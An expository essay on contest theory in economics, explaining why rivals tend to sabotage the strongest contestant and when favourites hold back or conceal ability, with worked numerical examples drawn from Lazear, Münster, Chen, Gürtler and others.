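# Why strong contestants attract sabotage and when they hold back or hide their strength

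## Contests, favourites and sabotage

In economics, a contest is a competition in which people or groups spend resources they cannot recover in order to win a prize. The survey *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) lists sports, lobbying, patent races, legal disputes and wars as examples. Contestants can improve their chances by raising their own performance or by sabotage, which means damaging a rival's performance. Since the 1980s, economists have studied whom contestants sabotage and how contestants behave when they expect to be sabotaged.

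### A promotion as a contest

The standard example of a contest is a promotion. When a vice-president becomes president of a company, their salary may triple overnight, although their skills do not. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, treated the president's salary as a prize. It need not match what the president contributes that year, because the hope of winning it makes all the vice-presidents work harder for years beforehand. The company fixes the prize in advance and gives it to whoever produces most, by however small a margin. Firms may prefer this to paying for output directly because rank is often easier to observe than output. Ranking also cancels out luck that affects everyone equally, such as a bad year for the whole company.

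Productive effort is work that burdens a contestant but raises their own output. Ability is how easily a contestant turns effort into output, and a lead is output already accumulated. A vice-president who signed several large contracts in January has a lead, perhaps through luck, while a colleague who can sign the same contracts with half the effort has greater ability. The favourite is the contestant more likely to win if nobody sabotages, and the other is the underdog.

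Sabotage is costly action that lowers a particular rival's output or raises that rival's cost of producing. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe Microsoft employees who withheld information from colleagues to stop them getting ahead in a ranking that decided bonuses and threatened jobs. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) repeats a journalist's story of an employee who won promotion after breaking into the office messaging system and altering appointment calendars. Firms also sabotage each other. In the 1890s the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen who, instead of selling, followed competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling their orders.

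Sabotage takes effort to carry out and hide, and the saboteur risks punishment. It can be legal, as negative campaign advertising usually is, and a lot of foul play is not sabotage as defined here. Taking banned drugs, for example, is cheating, but it improves the athlete's own performance without harming that of rivals. Harm done out of spite, without a prize as the aim, is also excluded.

### Why relative reward invites damage

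*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) examines how paying people by comparison can cause harm. The logic is already present in the earlier model of promotion, where each contestant's output is effort plus luck and the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two contestants' efforts. Reducing a rival's output by one unit therefore improves a contestant's chance of winning as much as raising their own output by one unit. A salesperson competing with a colleague for a single promotion gains when that colleague loses a sale, whereas one paid a simple commission does not.

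Suppose two equally able vice-presidents compete for a promotion worth $210,000, and each unit of difference between their outputs changes the chance of winning by five percentage points. Producing a unit or destroying one of the rival's is therefore worth $10,500. The first unit of work costs $1,000, the second $2,000 and so on, while the first unit of damage costs $6,000, the second $9,000 and the third $12,000. Each vice-president then produces ten units and destroys two of the other's, because the next unit of either would cost more than $10,500. The sabotage cancels out and their chances remain even, but each has spent $15,000 on it, and the company receives sixteen units of output instead of twenty.

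Lazear's remedy was to narrow the gap between winners' and losers' pay. Managers had long defended such "wage compression" as good for harmony, but Lazear pointed out that the better workers might resent it. The stronger argument for it is that a smaller prize makes sabotage less worthwhile. It also makes work less worthwhile, so, as Amegashie notes, output could rise or fall. In the example, halving the prize stops all sabotage, but each vice-president then produces only five units, so the company gets ten units instead of sixteen. If damage were easier, costing the saboteur a flat $5,500 for each of the first eight units and a prohibitive amount after that, halving the prize would help the company. It would still get ten units, whereas with the full prize each vice-president would destroy eight of the other's ten units and leave the company with four.

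A survey of Australian workers by Drago and Garvey, which Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss, provides some evidence that employees respond to this motive. Employees helped one another less when their pay depended on relative performance. Refusing to help is a mild form of sabotage, since it is easier than doing harm and much easier to excuse.

With more than two contestants the model needs a little more notation. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, writes output and payoff in a form that, at its simplest, comes to this:

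output = own effort − sabotage received + luck

payoff = (chance of winning × prize) − cost of effort and sabotage

Contestant *i* produces output qᵢ = xᵢ − Σsⱼᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is *i*'s effort, sⱼᵢ is the sabotage that rival *j* directs at *i*, summed over all rivals, and εᵢ is luck. The payoff is uᵢ = pᵢw − cᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance of having the highest output, w is the prize and cᵢ is the cost of everything *i* does. Losers receive nothing. For the same effort, cᵢ is lower for an abler contestant. The output equation holds only if a unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output however hard the victim works. With three or more contestants, each must also choose whom to damage, usually the strongest rival, and the damage helps the victim's other rivals as well as the saboteur.

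An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each contestant, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. It is a prediction of how contestants will end up behaving when they understand their situation, and it can leave all of them worse off than if they had agreed not to sabotage one another.

### Unequal contests without sabotage

Favourites sometimes slacken for reasons other than fear of sabotage. The best-known is what economists call the discouragement effect. An underdog with little chance of winning gains little from extra effort and so tries less hard, which means the favourite can ease off too.

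*Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) includes a model that gives simple numbers. The contest works like a raffle, with each contestant's chance of winning equal to their share of total effort. The prize is worth 1. Each unit of effort subtracts 1 from the payoff of a contestant with ability 1, and 2 from the payoff of a contestant with ability ½.

| Abilities | First contestant's effort | Second contestant's effort | First contestant's chance |
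|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| ½ and ½ | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1/2 |
| 1 and ½ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2/3 |

A fair comparison within the table holds one contestant's ability fixed and changes the opponent. The stronger contestant puts in effort of 0.25 against an equal and 0.22 against a weaker rival. The weaker one puts in 0.125 against an equal and 0.11 against a stronger rival. Both work about a ninth less when the match is uneven. The favourite's payoff is 0.44 in an uneven match, compared with 0.25 in an even one.

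Both contestants can slacken in a lopsided contest because extra effort helps only when it changes the result, which it seldom does when one is much stronger. But this depends on how luck is distributed. In the promotion example, an extra unit of output raised the chance of winning by five percentage points however far apart the contestants were, so a weaker rival would not have changed anyone's effort. If small differences in luck are common and large ones rare, an extra unit matters most in a close race, and both contestants ease off as the gap in ability grows.

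Drugov and Ryvkin conclude that the effect has no robust theoretical foundation in single-round contests. In some standard models inequality raises total effort, because the favourite's effort rises by more than the underdog's falls. In others the result depends on what the unequal pair is compared with. In the table, replacing one of two strong contestants with a weak one cuts total effort from 0.5 to 0.33, but an evenly matched pair with the same average ability (¾ each) would put in only 0.375. Most of the fall therefore comes from lower average ability, and only about a quarter of it from the inequality itself.

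There is better evidence that underdogs become discouraged than that favourites relax. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020. Darts suits the question because players do not interfere with each other's throws, and a partly random draw decides who meets whom. As the gap in ability widened, underdogs performed worse, even when the gap was moderate, while favourites performed somewhat better. Brox and Goller suggest that strong players may choke in close matches or may dread losing to a much weaker opponent. March and Sahm (2016) found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*. People invested less against a stronger opponent than against an equal, but they invested as much against a weaker opponent as against an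 equal.

The darts data do show favourites easing off when a stronger opponent was likely in the next round. They performed worse in the current match, while underdogs' performance did not change. There was no sabotage here either, so a drop in a favourite's effort is poor evidence, on its own, that the favourite fears attack. A better test would keep the contestants and the prize the same, vary only the rivals' power to do damage, and measure whether the favourite's effort changes.

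Without sabotage, a favourite may have good reason to show its strength. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, considered two unequal contestants who can commit to a level of effort in advance. The favourite commits to more effort than it would otherwise choose, and the underdog to less. In the raffle model, if a favourite with ability 1 visibly commits to an effort of 0.5 before an underdog with ability ½ chooses, the underdog does best to make no effort. The favourite then wins for certain, and its payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.5. Showing strength helps here because the underdog can respond only by changing its own effort. If the underdog can also sabotage the favourite, the same display may provoke an attack.

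### Three responses to expected sabotage

A strong contestant who expects sabotage can hold back, which means reducing productive effort or investment because success would attract attack. A vice-president who drops a promising project for fear of becoming a target is holding back, and the company loses the project. Concealment means keeping rivals from learning one's ability or lead. The vice-president might finish the project with no less effort but keep the results secret until the week of the decision. Understatement is a form of concealment in which a contestant claims less ability or progress than they have, for instance by telling colleagues that the finished project is months behind.

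The three can look the same to colleagues, who in each case see a vice-president with few achievements, but they require different conditions. Holding back can make sense even when all contestants know one another's ability. Concealment requires rivals who are uncertain about a contestant's ability, and understatement also requires rivals who might believe the claim. Münster's model assumes that all contestants know one another's costs, so it can explain why a strong contestant would stay out of the contest altogether, but not why one would hide ability.

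## Why rivals aim at the strongest contestant

The idea that the most dangerous rival is usually the best target goes back at least to Martin Shubik's 1954 analysis of the "truel", a shooting contest between three people, which Chowdhury and Gürtler describe. Shubik noticed that the best shot may not be the most likely to survive. Suppose the three hit their target 80%, 70% and 50% of the time, and each fires once, at the same moment, at the better shot of the other two. The best shot is fired at by both rivals and has a 15% chance of surviving. The second-best is fired at only by the best shot and has a 20% chance. The worst shot is sure to survive because nobody fires at them.

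*Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) shows that in a model of a three-candidate election, no candidate attacks the weaker of their two opponents. Any negative campaigning therefore either targets the front-runner or comes from the front-runner.

Münster modeled contests with at least three contestants and a single prize. The contestants choose their effort and sabotage at the same time, and luck affects each of them independently. The damage one saboteur does doesn't depend on the damage others do, and all rivals are equally easy to damage. Contestants also know one another's costs, since otherwise they couldn't identify the strongest. This assumption fits colleagues who work together every day and often know each other's abilities better than their boss does. Münster suggests that firms would make better promotion decisions if they kept the candidates apart.

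### Why damage to the likelier winner gains more

Suppose three vice-presidents, Ana, Ben and Carl, are competing for one promotion. Ben is more likely to win than Carl, and Ana is deciding which of them to sabotage. Beating Ben gets her nothing unless she also beats Carl.

If Ana's own output is fixed and gives her a 40% chance of beating Ben and an 80% chance of beating Carl, she has a 32% chance of beating both and being promoted. Damaging Ben enough to raise her chance against him by ten percentage points increases her chance of promotion to 40% (50% of 80%). The same ten-point gain against Carl increases it only to 36% (40% of 90%). Damaging Ben helps her twice as much because beating one rival gets her promoted only if she also beats the other, and she is twice as likely to beat Carl as Ben.

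Münster's Lemma 1 makes this a general result. As before, pᵢ is the chance that contestant *i* wins, and sᵢⱼ is the sabotage that *i* directs at *j*. If each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of output, then

pⱼ > pₖ if and only if ∂pᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ > ∂pᵢ/∂sᵢₖ

∂pᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ is the rate at which *i*'s chance of winning rises as *i* sabotages *j* more. So whenever *j* is more likely to win than *k*, a little extra damage to *j* helps *i* more than the same damage to *k*. The lemma holds for any levels of effort and sabotage, not only equilibrium levels. If a unit of sabotage destroys more or less than one unit of output, the same comparison holds per unit of output destroyed.

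The proof follows Ana's reasoning. Fix *i*'s luck, and let zⱼ be *i*'s output minus the output that *j* would have without luck. Contestant *i* beats *j* if *j*'s luck falls below zⱼ, which happens with probability F(zⱼ). One more unit of damage to *j* raises zⱼ by one unit, and the probability of beating *j* then rises at the rate f(zⱼ), which measures how often *j*'s luck lands close to that value. Since *i* must beat *k* too,

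gain from damaging *j* = f(zⱼ) × F(zₖ)

gain from damaging *k* = f(zₖ) × F(zⱼ)

With more than three contestants, the chance of beating all the remaining rivals multiplies both gains equally. Because *j* is the stronger rival, zⱼ is smaller than zₖ, so F(zₖ) is larger than F(zⱼ), which is the effect in Ana's example. But in that example, the same damage would gain her ten points against either rival, so f(zⱼ) and f(zₖ) are equal. In general they differ, and the difference can favour attacking the weaker rival.

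### What the result assumes about luck

To ensure that this second effect never outweighs the first, Münster assumes that the distribution of luck is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of F is concave. Equivalently, the ratio f(z)/F(z) falls as z rises. This is enough because dividing both gains above by F(zⱼ) × F(zₖ) shows that damaging *j* brings a larger gain than damaging *k* whenever f(zⱼ)/F(zⱼ) is larger than f(zₖ)/F(zₖ).

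The ratio compares how often *i* and a rival finish close together with how often *i* beats that rival. When luck has a log-concave distribution, the stronger the rival, the more likely a win over them is to be narrow. A little damage can change the result when the finish is close.

Most of the distributions that economists use to model luck meet the condition. *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) lists the normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions among those that do. The condition fails for Student's t and the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme luck is much more common.

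Suppose Ana's own luck is zero. If luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 0.80 against a rival with the same expected output and 3.28 against one three units stronger. If luck follows the standard Cauchy distribution, the ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.31. When a much stronger rival loses under Cauchy luck, it is usually because of luck so bad that a little extra damage would have made no difference. If the best vice-president can lose the promotion only through a scandal that would ruin any candidate, Ana gains little by spoiling a few of that person's sales. In contests like this, the lemma does not guarantee that the strongest rival is the best target.

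### From the choice of target to equal chances

The lemma describes what a contestant gains from sabotage, and Münster also considers its costs to predict what contestants do. He assumes that each additional unit of sabotage costs a contestant at least as much as the last, and that the cost doesn't depend on which rival is targeted. A contestant sabotages a rival until the cost of another unit would exceed the gain. Since damaging a stronger rival brings a larger gain, the contestant sabotages that rival more.

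It follows that in any equilibrium, if *j* has a higher expected output than *k*, every other contestant who sabotages either of them directs more sabotage at *j* than at *k* (Proposition 1). Expected output is measured after sabotage, so the result concerns contestants who stay ahead despite being attacked.

By Corollary 1, sabotage by third parties can narrow or close the gap between two contestants, but cannot reverse it. If Ben is ahead of Carl counting only their own efforts and the damage they do to each other, the other contestants destroy at least as much of Ben's output as of Carl's. But if they destroyed so much that Carl overtook Ben, Carl would be the more dangerous rival, and by Proposition 1 they would be directing their sabotage mainly at Carl.

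Münster cautions that the corollary does not mean every contest becomes more even when sabotage is possible. If all the contestants work equally well but some are much better saboteurs, sabotage may create a gap that was not there before.

Sabotage makes every contestant equally likely to win only under two further assumptions. Each unit of sabotage must destroy the same amount of output, however much the contestant has already directed at that victim, and a contestant's costs must depend on their total sabotage, not on how they divide it among rivals. Under these assumptions, each of the *n* contestants has a 1/*n* chance of winning in an interior equilibrium, where every contestant works and sabotages every rival (Proposition 2).

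Suppose Ana is sabotaging both Ben and Carl, and Ben is more likely to win. If she shifted a little sabotage from Carl to Ben, her total sabotage and her costs would stay the same, but by Lemma 1 her chance of winning would rise. Since she could do better, this is not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, Ben and Carl must therefore have equal chances. Ben faces the same choice between Ana and Carl, so those two must also have equal chances, and all three are equally likely to win.

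The argument holds whatever Carl does, as long as two contestants each spread their sabotage over all their rivals. None of the contestants has to want a fair contest, because each attacks whichever rival is ahead and stops shifting sabotage only when no rival is ahead of another.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally able, and everything costs Carl twice as much. Ana and Ben each pay (x² + S²)/2, where x is effort and S is the total sabotage they supply, and Carl pays x² + S². The prize is worth 4.5. Luck follows a Gumbel distribution with scale 1, a lopsided bell curve in which very good luck is more common than very bad luck. It gives a simple formula for the chance of winning. If *m* is a contestant's output before luck,

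chance of winning = eᵐ ÷ (the sum of eᵐ over all contestants)

Under this formula, extra effort raises a contestant's chance of winning at the rate p(1 − p), where p is their current chance. Extra sabotage raises the saboteur's chance at a rate equal to their own chance multiplied by the victim's. Sabotaging a victim who is twice as likely to win therefore raises the saboteur's chance twice as fast, which illustrates Lemma 1.

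In an interior equilibrium, each contestant has a 1/3 chance of winning. Extra effort raises a contestant's chance by 2/9 per unit, which is worth 1 when the prize is 4.5. At effort level x, the marginal cost of effort is x for Ana and Ben and 2x for Carl, so Ana and Ben choose an effort of 1 and Carl chooses 0.5. Extra sabotage raises a contestant's chance by 1/9 per unit, which is worth 0.5, so Ana and Ben each supply 0.5 units of sabotage and Carl supplies 0.25.

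Total effort is 2.5 and total sabotage is 1.25, which leaves 1.25 units of output before luck. For the three to have equal chances, each must keep about 0.417 units. Ana and Ben must therefore each lose 0.583 to sabotage, and Carl must lose 0.083.

| | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sabotage supplied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sabotage suffered | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
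| Output before luck | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Chance of winning | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chance if nobody could sabotage | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.194 |

The two able contestants, Ana and Ben, each suffer seven times as much sabotage as Carl, and much of it comes from each other. In one equilibrium, Ana and Ben each direct about 0.458 at the other and 0.042 at Carl, while Carl directs 0.125 at each of them. Münster's model determines how much sabotage each contestant supplies and suffers, but not who attacks whom. For instance, Ben could do all of the damage to Carl if the others adjusted their targets to match.

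Sabotage also changes how hard the three work. If nobody could sabotage, Ana and Ben would each choose an effort of about 1.08 and Carl about 0.35. With sabotage, Ana and Ben work slightly less and Carl works more. These changes in effort alone would raise Carl's chance of winning from 0.194 to about 0.233, and the damage from sabotage raises it the rest of the way to one third.

Because Carl is as likely to win as Ana or Ben, winning no longer depends on ability. An employer who uses the contest to find the best president would do as well to pick one of the three at random. Ana and Ben still produce twice as much as Carl before the sabotage, and the three have different costs, so their payoffs differ.

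Münster's Proposition 3 generalizes the pattern in the table. It keeps the assumptions of Proposition 2 and separates the cost of working from the cost of sabotage. Since everyone has the same chance of winning, extra effort is worth the same to all of them, and those who find work easier do more of it. For expected outputs to be equal, a contestant who puts in one more unit of effort than another must also suffer one more unit of sabotage. Ana puts in 0.5 more units of effort than Carl and suffers 0.5 more units of sabotage. Skill at sabotage does not affect this comparison, although in a model by Chen (2003), which makes different assumptions about damage, ability at work matters relative to ability at sabotage.

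Münster relates these results to research on workplace bullying. Some psychologists have found that victims are more punctual, conscientious and achievement-oriented than their colleagues, as we would expect if rivals target the most productive workers. But this support is weak, because psychologists often explain the same finding by saying that very hard workers may break group norms, and in other studies the victims are people who handle conflict badly.

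The assumption that a contestant can switch targets at no extra cost matters a great deal. A second act of sabotage against the same colleague is often harder than the first, because the victim is on guard or others have become suspicious. Suppose each contestant's cost of damage rises separately for each victim, so that Ana's total cost is (x² + s₁² + s₂²)/2, where s₁ and s₂ are her sabotage against Ben and Carl, and Carl's costs are again double. Ana now has a reason to spread her sabotage more evenly, because the first units against Carl add little to her cost. The chances of winning are about 0.39 each for Ana and Ben and 0.22 for Carl. Ana still directs more sabotage at Ben than at Carl, as Proposition 1 requires, but the contest is barely more equal than it would be if nobody could sabotage.

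### How unequal the contestants can be

Even when contestants can switch targets freely, the stronger contestants may be too far ahead for sabotage to make everyone's chances equal. In the example, suppose everything costs Carl 2.5 times as much as the others. He then chooses an effort of 0.4 and carries out 0.2 units of sabotage. The three contestants must direct all their sabotage at Ana and Ben to bring them down to his level. If Carl's costs were higher still, equal chances would require the others to help him, which they have no reason to do.

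For two able contestants and one weaker one, the limit in Münster's Proposition 6 is a cost ratio of 5/2. The result also requires luck to matter enough relative to the prize. Otherwise a contestant might do better by abandoning the predicted effort altogether, for instance by giving up. With three contestants and luck that follows a Gumbel distribution of scale 1, any prize below about 8.3 is small enough, so the example meets this requirement.

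Beyond the limit, sabotage still narrows the gap. If everything costs Carl four times as much as it costs the others, Ana and Ben sabotage only each other, while Carl sabotages both. Ana and Ben then each have about a 0.35 chance of winning, and Carl has about a 0.30 chance. If nobody could sabotage, Ana and Ben would each have about a 0.42 chance, and Carl would have about a 0.16 chance.

A single strong contestant is harder to pull down. Suppose Ben becomes as weak as Carl, so that everything costs both of them twice as much as it costs Ana. Ana has only weaker rivals to sabotage, and her sabotage keeps them further behind her. Ben and Carl direct all their sabotage at her, but they produce less than she does. Her chance of winning falls from about 0.50 to 0.42, which is still well above one third. Münster finds that, with one strong contestant and two weaker ones, their chances become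 equal only if the cost ratio is at most 1.6.

*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) extends the calculation to three contestants who all have different costs. When only the winner gets a prize, each contestant's effort must be more than a fifth of the other two's combined effort. Carl meets this condition in the original example, because his effort is 0.5 and a fifth of the others' combined effort is 0.4. The condition is necessary for an interior equilibrium but not sufficient. It could hold even when one able contestant faces two rivals whose costs are almost four times as high, well above Münster's limit of 1.6. It ensures that every contestant suffers some sabotage, but all the sabotage against Ben and Carl could come from Ana. An interior equilibrium also requires Ben and Carl to sabotage each other.

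The limit also depends on the number of contestants. If *l* of the *n* contestants are able and *l* is at least 2, the highest cost ratio that allows equal chances is 1 + n/(l(n − 2)). With only one able contestant, it is 1 + n(n − 2)/(n² − 2n + 2). Both formulas assume the same kind of costs as the example.

| Able contestants | Weaker contestants | Highest cost ratio for equal chances |
|---|---|---|
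| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.14 |

Sabotage can do less to equalise contestants' chances in a large contest because the saboteur shares the benefit with more rivals. If Ana, Ben and Carl have equal chances of winning and Ana sabotages Ben, she and Carl each gain half of the chance he loses. With ten contestants, she would gain only a ninth, and the other eight rivals would gain the rest. In Münster's example, a contestant's total sabotage is therefore half of their effort when there are three contestants and a ninth of it when there are ten. If even the first unit of sabotage has a downside for the saboteur, there may be no sabotage at all in a large contest.

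Complete equalisation therefore requires that the contestants be few and not too unequal, and that each be able to switch targets freely. The tendency to aim at the strongest rival holds more widely, because Proposition 1 also covers equilibria in which some contestants suffer no sabotage.

### Why two contestants are different

With only two contestants, each can sabotage only the other, so each chooses only how much to sabotage. The stronger contestant does not necessarily face more sabotage.

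Suppose Ben withdraws from the original example, leaving Ana against Carl, whose costs are double hers. Each one's chance of winning rises by as much as the other's falls, so a unit of damage is worth the same to both. But damage costs Carl twice as much, so he does half as much of it. Ana destroys about 0.92 units of his output, and he destroys about 0.46 units of hers. Her chance of winning is about 0.63 if neither can sabotage and about 0.71 if both can, so sabotage helps the favourite in this contest. If Ben returns and the costs and prize stay the same, all three have an equal chance of winning.

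This result depends on Ana being better at sabotage as well as at work. If she and Carl found sabotage equally difficult, they would sabotage each other equally and the damage would cancel out. In other two-contestant models, the favourite does suffer more. In Skaperdas and Grofman's model, for example, the front-runner campaigns more positively and less negatively than its only opponent, so it receives more attacks than it makes. This happens because the two sides choose different amounts of attack, since neither has anyone else to aim at.

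Contestants in a knockout competition can choose whom to sabotage, even though each match has only two players. Münster points out that a semi-finalist cares who wins the other semi-final. Sabotaging the stronger player in that match, or helping the weaker one, improves the semi-finalist's odds of an easier final.

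## When sabotage falls on someone else

In Münster's model, every contestant has most to gain from damaging the strongest rival. But his contestants compete individually, in a single round, for a single prize, and they are all equally easy to damage. One saboteur's attack on a victim also does not make another's less effective. When one of these conditions changes, a weaker contestant can become the better target.

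### When attacks overlap

If Ana and Carl each destroy two of Ben's sales in Münster's model, Ben loses four. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, assumes instead that attacks on the same victim overlap, so that each does less harm than the one before, whoever carries it out. As Münster restates the model, contestant *i*'s output is

qᵢ = aᵢxᵢ − g(Σbⱼsⱼᵢ) + εᵢ

Here aᵢ is *i*'s ability at work, bⱼ is *j*'s ability at sabotage, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly as total sabotage grows. All contestants have the same cost function, which depends on the sum of a contestant's own effort and sabotage, so an hour of sabotage raises it as much as an hour of work.

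Suppose all three are equally good at sabotage and g is three times the square root of the total. The first unit of sabotage against Ben destroys 3 units of his output, but the second destroys only 1.24. If Carl has already supplied the first unit, Ana can destroy another 1.24 units of Ben's output or 3 units of Carl's. She should choose Ben only if each unit he loses helps her at least 2.4 times as much as a unit lost by Carl. Ben could easily be the more dangerous rival and still fall short of that ratio. Münster reports that in Chen's model, unlike his own, the contestant with the highest expected output does not necessarily suffer the most sabotage.

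Chen's model also changes which kind of ability attracts attack. In an interior equilibrium, each contestant divides their time so that another hour of work would help them as much as another hour of sabotage against either rival. Raising one's own output by a unit is as good as lowering both rivals' outputs by a unit each. With three contestants, these two facts together give one condition for each contestant *i* with rivals *j* and *k*:

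1/g′(Sⱼ) + 1/g′(Sₖ) = bᵢ/aᵢ

Sⱼ is the total sabotage that *j* suffers, weighted by the attackers' skill, and g′(Sⱼ) is the output that a little more sabotage would destroy. Since g′ falls as sabotage accumulates, the left side is large when *i*'s rivals suffer heavily. A contestant who is much better at sabotage than at work therefore has badly damaged rivals. Solving the three conditions together shows that the contestant with the highest ratio of working ability to sabotage ability suffers most, whereas in Münster's model only working ability determined who suffered most.

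Suppose Ana and Carl have an ability of 1 at both work and sabotage, while Ben is 10% better at work and 20% better at sabotage. With the same square-root function, Ben loses about 2.05 units of output to sabotage and the other two lose about 2.45 each. All three put in the same total of effort and sabotage, but Ben puts more of his into sabotage. If luck follows the Gumbel distribution used earlier, Ben has a 29% chance of winning and the others have 35% each, so the best worker is the least likely to win even though he suffers the least damage.

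The usual result still mostly holds. Chen's main finding is that more able members of an organisation attract more attacks, and if everyone is equally good at sabotage, the best worker suffers the most sabotage.

The condition above does not depend on the prize. As Amegashie points out, a larger prize in Chen's model increases work but not sabotage, so Lazear's remedy of narrowing the pay gap would reduce output without reducing sabotage. Amegashie attributes this result to a special linearity assumption, and most other models support Lazear's remedy.

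### Easy victims

A contestant may be a good target simply because they are easy to harm. Münster's example is a new worker who relies on colleagues for information about the job. Withholding that information would hurt the new worker but have little effect on someone who had been at the firm for ten years.

To include such differences, Münster multiplies the sabotage that contestant *i* suffers by a number bᵢ, which here measures vulnerability, not skill at sabotage. He still assumes that contestants can switch targets at no extra cost. His Proposition 5 states that, in an interior equilibrium, *j* is more likely to win than *k* if and only if *j* is less vulnerable. If Ana sabotages both Ben and Carl, the last unit of sabotage must help her equally against each. If Carl is easier to damage, destroying a unit of his output must therefore be worth less to her, which means he is less likely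 to win.

Suppose the prize is 4.5, luck follows the Gumbel distribution, and all three contestants have Ana's costs from the earlier example. Carl is new, and a unit of sabotage destroys 1.5 units of his output but only one unit of Ana's or Ben's. The gain from destroying a unit of a rival's output is proportional to that rival's chance of winning, so Carl's chance must be two thirds of Ben's. Ana and Ben each win with probability 3/8 and Carl with probability 1/4. Carl loses 0.78 units of output to sabotage and the others lose 0.58 each, even though slightly less effort goes into sabotaging Carl than into sabotaging either Ana or Ben.

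Now suppose that Carl is also the best worker, and that effort is half as burdensome for him as for the others. He doubles his effort from 0.84 to 1.69. Ana and Ben respond by shifting sabotage from each other to him, so his losses rise to 1.41 units and his chance of winning is still 1/4. Ability would begin to help him only if he became so productive that Ana and Ben were already directing all their sabotage at him.

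Vulnerability therefore determines who is likely to lose, while ability affects how much sabotage it takes. An employer who promotes the winner selects for resistance to sabotage, which may have little to do with being a good president. Münster's model also implies that colleagues may attack someone because that person threatens to win or because that person is easy to harm. Evidence that hard workers attract bullying supports the first explanation only if those workers are not also easier to harm.

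### Avoiding last place

Ana concentrated on Ben because only one vice-president could be promoted. Suppose instead that two of the three will be promoted. Ana then needs to beat only one of her rivals.

As before, she has a 40% chance of beating Ben and an 80% chance of beating Carl. She comes last if she loses to both, which happens 12% of the time (60% of 20%). If she damages Ben and gains ten percentage points against him, her risk of coming last falls to 10% (50% of 20%). The same gain against Carl cuts it to 6% (60% of 10%). Carl is now the better target because he is the rival she is more likely to beat, and beating him keeps her out of last place when Ben beats her.

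Huang and colleagues analyse contests between three people with a separate prize for each rank. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the prizes for first, second and third place, the expected prize is

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) × chance of coming first − (W₂ − W₃) × chance of coming last

In the example, damaging Ben, the stronger rival, raises Ana's chance of coming first by eight percentage points and lowers her risk of coming last by two. Damaging Carl, the weaker rival, raises her chance of coming first by four points and lowers her risk of coming last by six. She therefore prefers to attack Ben when the gap at the top is larger than the gap at the bottom, and Carl when it is smaller.

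The numbers balance only because Ana can gain the same ten points against either rival. In general, the better target also depends on how luck is distributed. When only first place won a prize, log-concave luck was enough to make the stronger rival the better target. Huang and colleagues show that when only last place brings a loss, the weaker rival is the better target if luck has an increasing failure rate, as the normal distribution does. An increasing failure rate means that if a contestant's luck is at least a certain level, the chance that it is barely above that level rises as the level rises.

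If the two gaps are equal, Ana's expected prize depends only on how many rivals she expects to beat, so she gains most by sabotaging the rival most likely to finish close to her. If luck has the usual bell-shaped, log-concave distribution, that is the rival nearest to her in expected output, who may be stronger or weaker than she is.

Huang and colleagues find that some prize structures that attach enough weight to last place have an equilibrium in which each of three contestants attacks only the weaker of their two rivals. If Ana is the ablest and Carl the least able, Ana and Ben both attack Carl, Carl attacks Ben, and nobody attacks Ana. Sabotage then widens the differences in ability that it would narrow in a single-prize contest. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend multiple prizes to organisations that want to select the best person, although the result requires further conditions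 on luck and on how quickly costs rise.

Many real ranking systems, such as the one at Microsoft, create both motives. An employee near the top might gain most from hindering the leader, while one near the bottom might gain most from making sure somebody else does worse.

### The less able members of a team

Gürtler (2005), in *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, considers contests between teams. One of his examples is the competition among eight international teams of architects to design the new World Trade Center. In his model, two teams each have one able and one less able member. The winning team splits the prize equally, so nobody has a reason to sabotage a teammate, but each member can sabotage either member of the other team.

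Gürtler finds that all the sabotage falls on the less able members. One reason is that effort has diminishing returns. The able member works harder, so losing an hour of that person's work hurts the team less than losing an hour of a less able colleague's. A second reason is that the members' efforts complement each other. The able member's work is worth more when a colleague can use it, so disabling the colleague also wastes some of the able member's work.

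Gürtler illustrates this with a team whose output is √x₁ + √x₂ + kx₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the members' efforts and k measures how strongly the efforts complement each other. Suppose the able member's effort is 5 and the other's is 2, and a rival can destroy one unit of either.

| Target | Loss from diminishing returns | Loss from complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| Able member (5 falls to 4) | 0.24 | 2k |
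| Less able member (2 falls to 1) | 0.41 | 5k |

The rival does more damage by attacking the less able member, whatever the value of k. In equilibrium, the able members work harder than their teammates and suffer no sabotage, which further widens the gap between the two members' contributions.

The result differs from Münster's because Carl is now Ben's teammate. Carl matters little to Ana as a separate rival, since she will probably beat him anyway, but he matters a great deal as Ben's teammate because the team needs what he produces. However, Gürtler assumes that the team would produce the same if its two members swapped effort levels. If a team depends on its best member for something nobody else can do, such as a research group with a single expert in a key technique, rivals might do more harm by attacking that person. And if members' contributions simply added up, with no diminishing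 returns or complementarity, it would make no difference whom the rivals attacked.

### Sabotaging a future opponent

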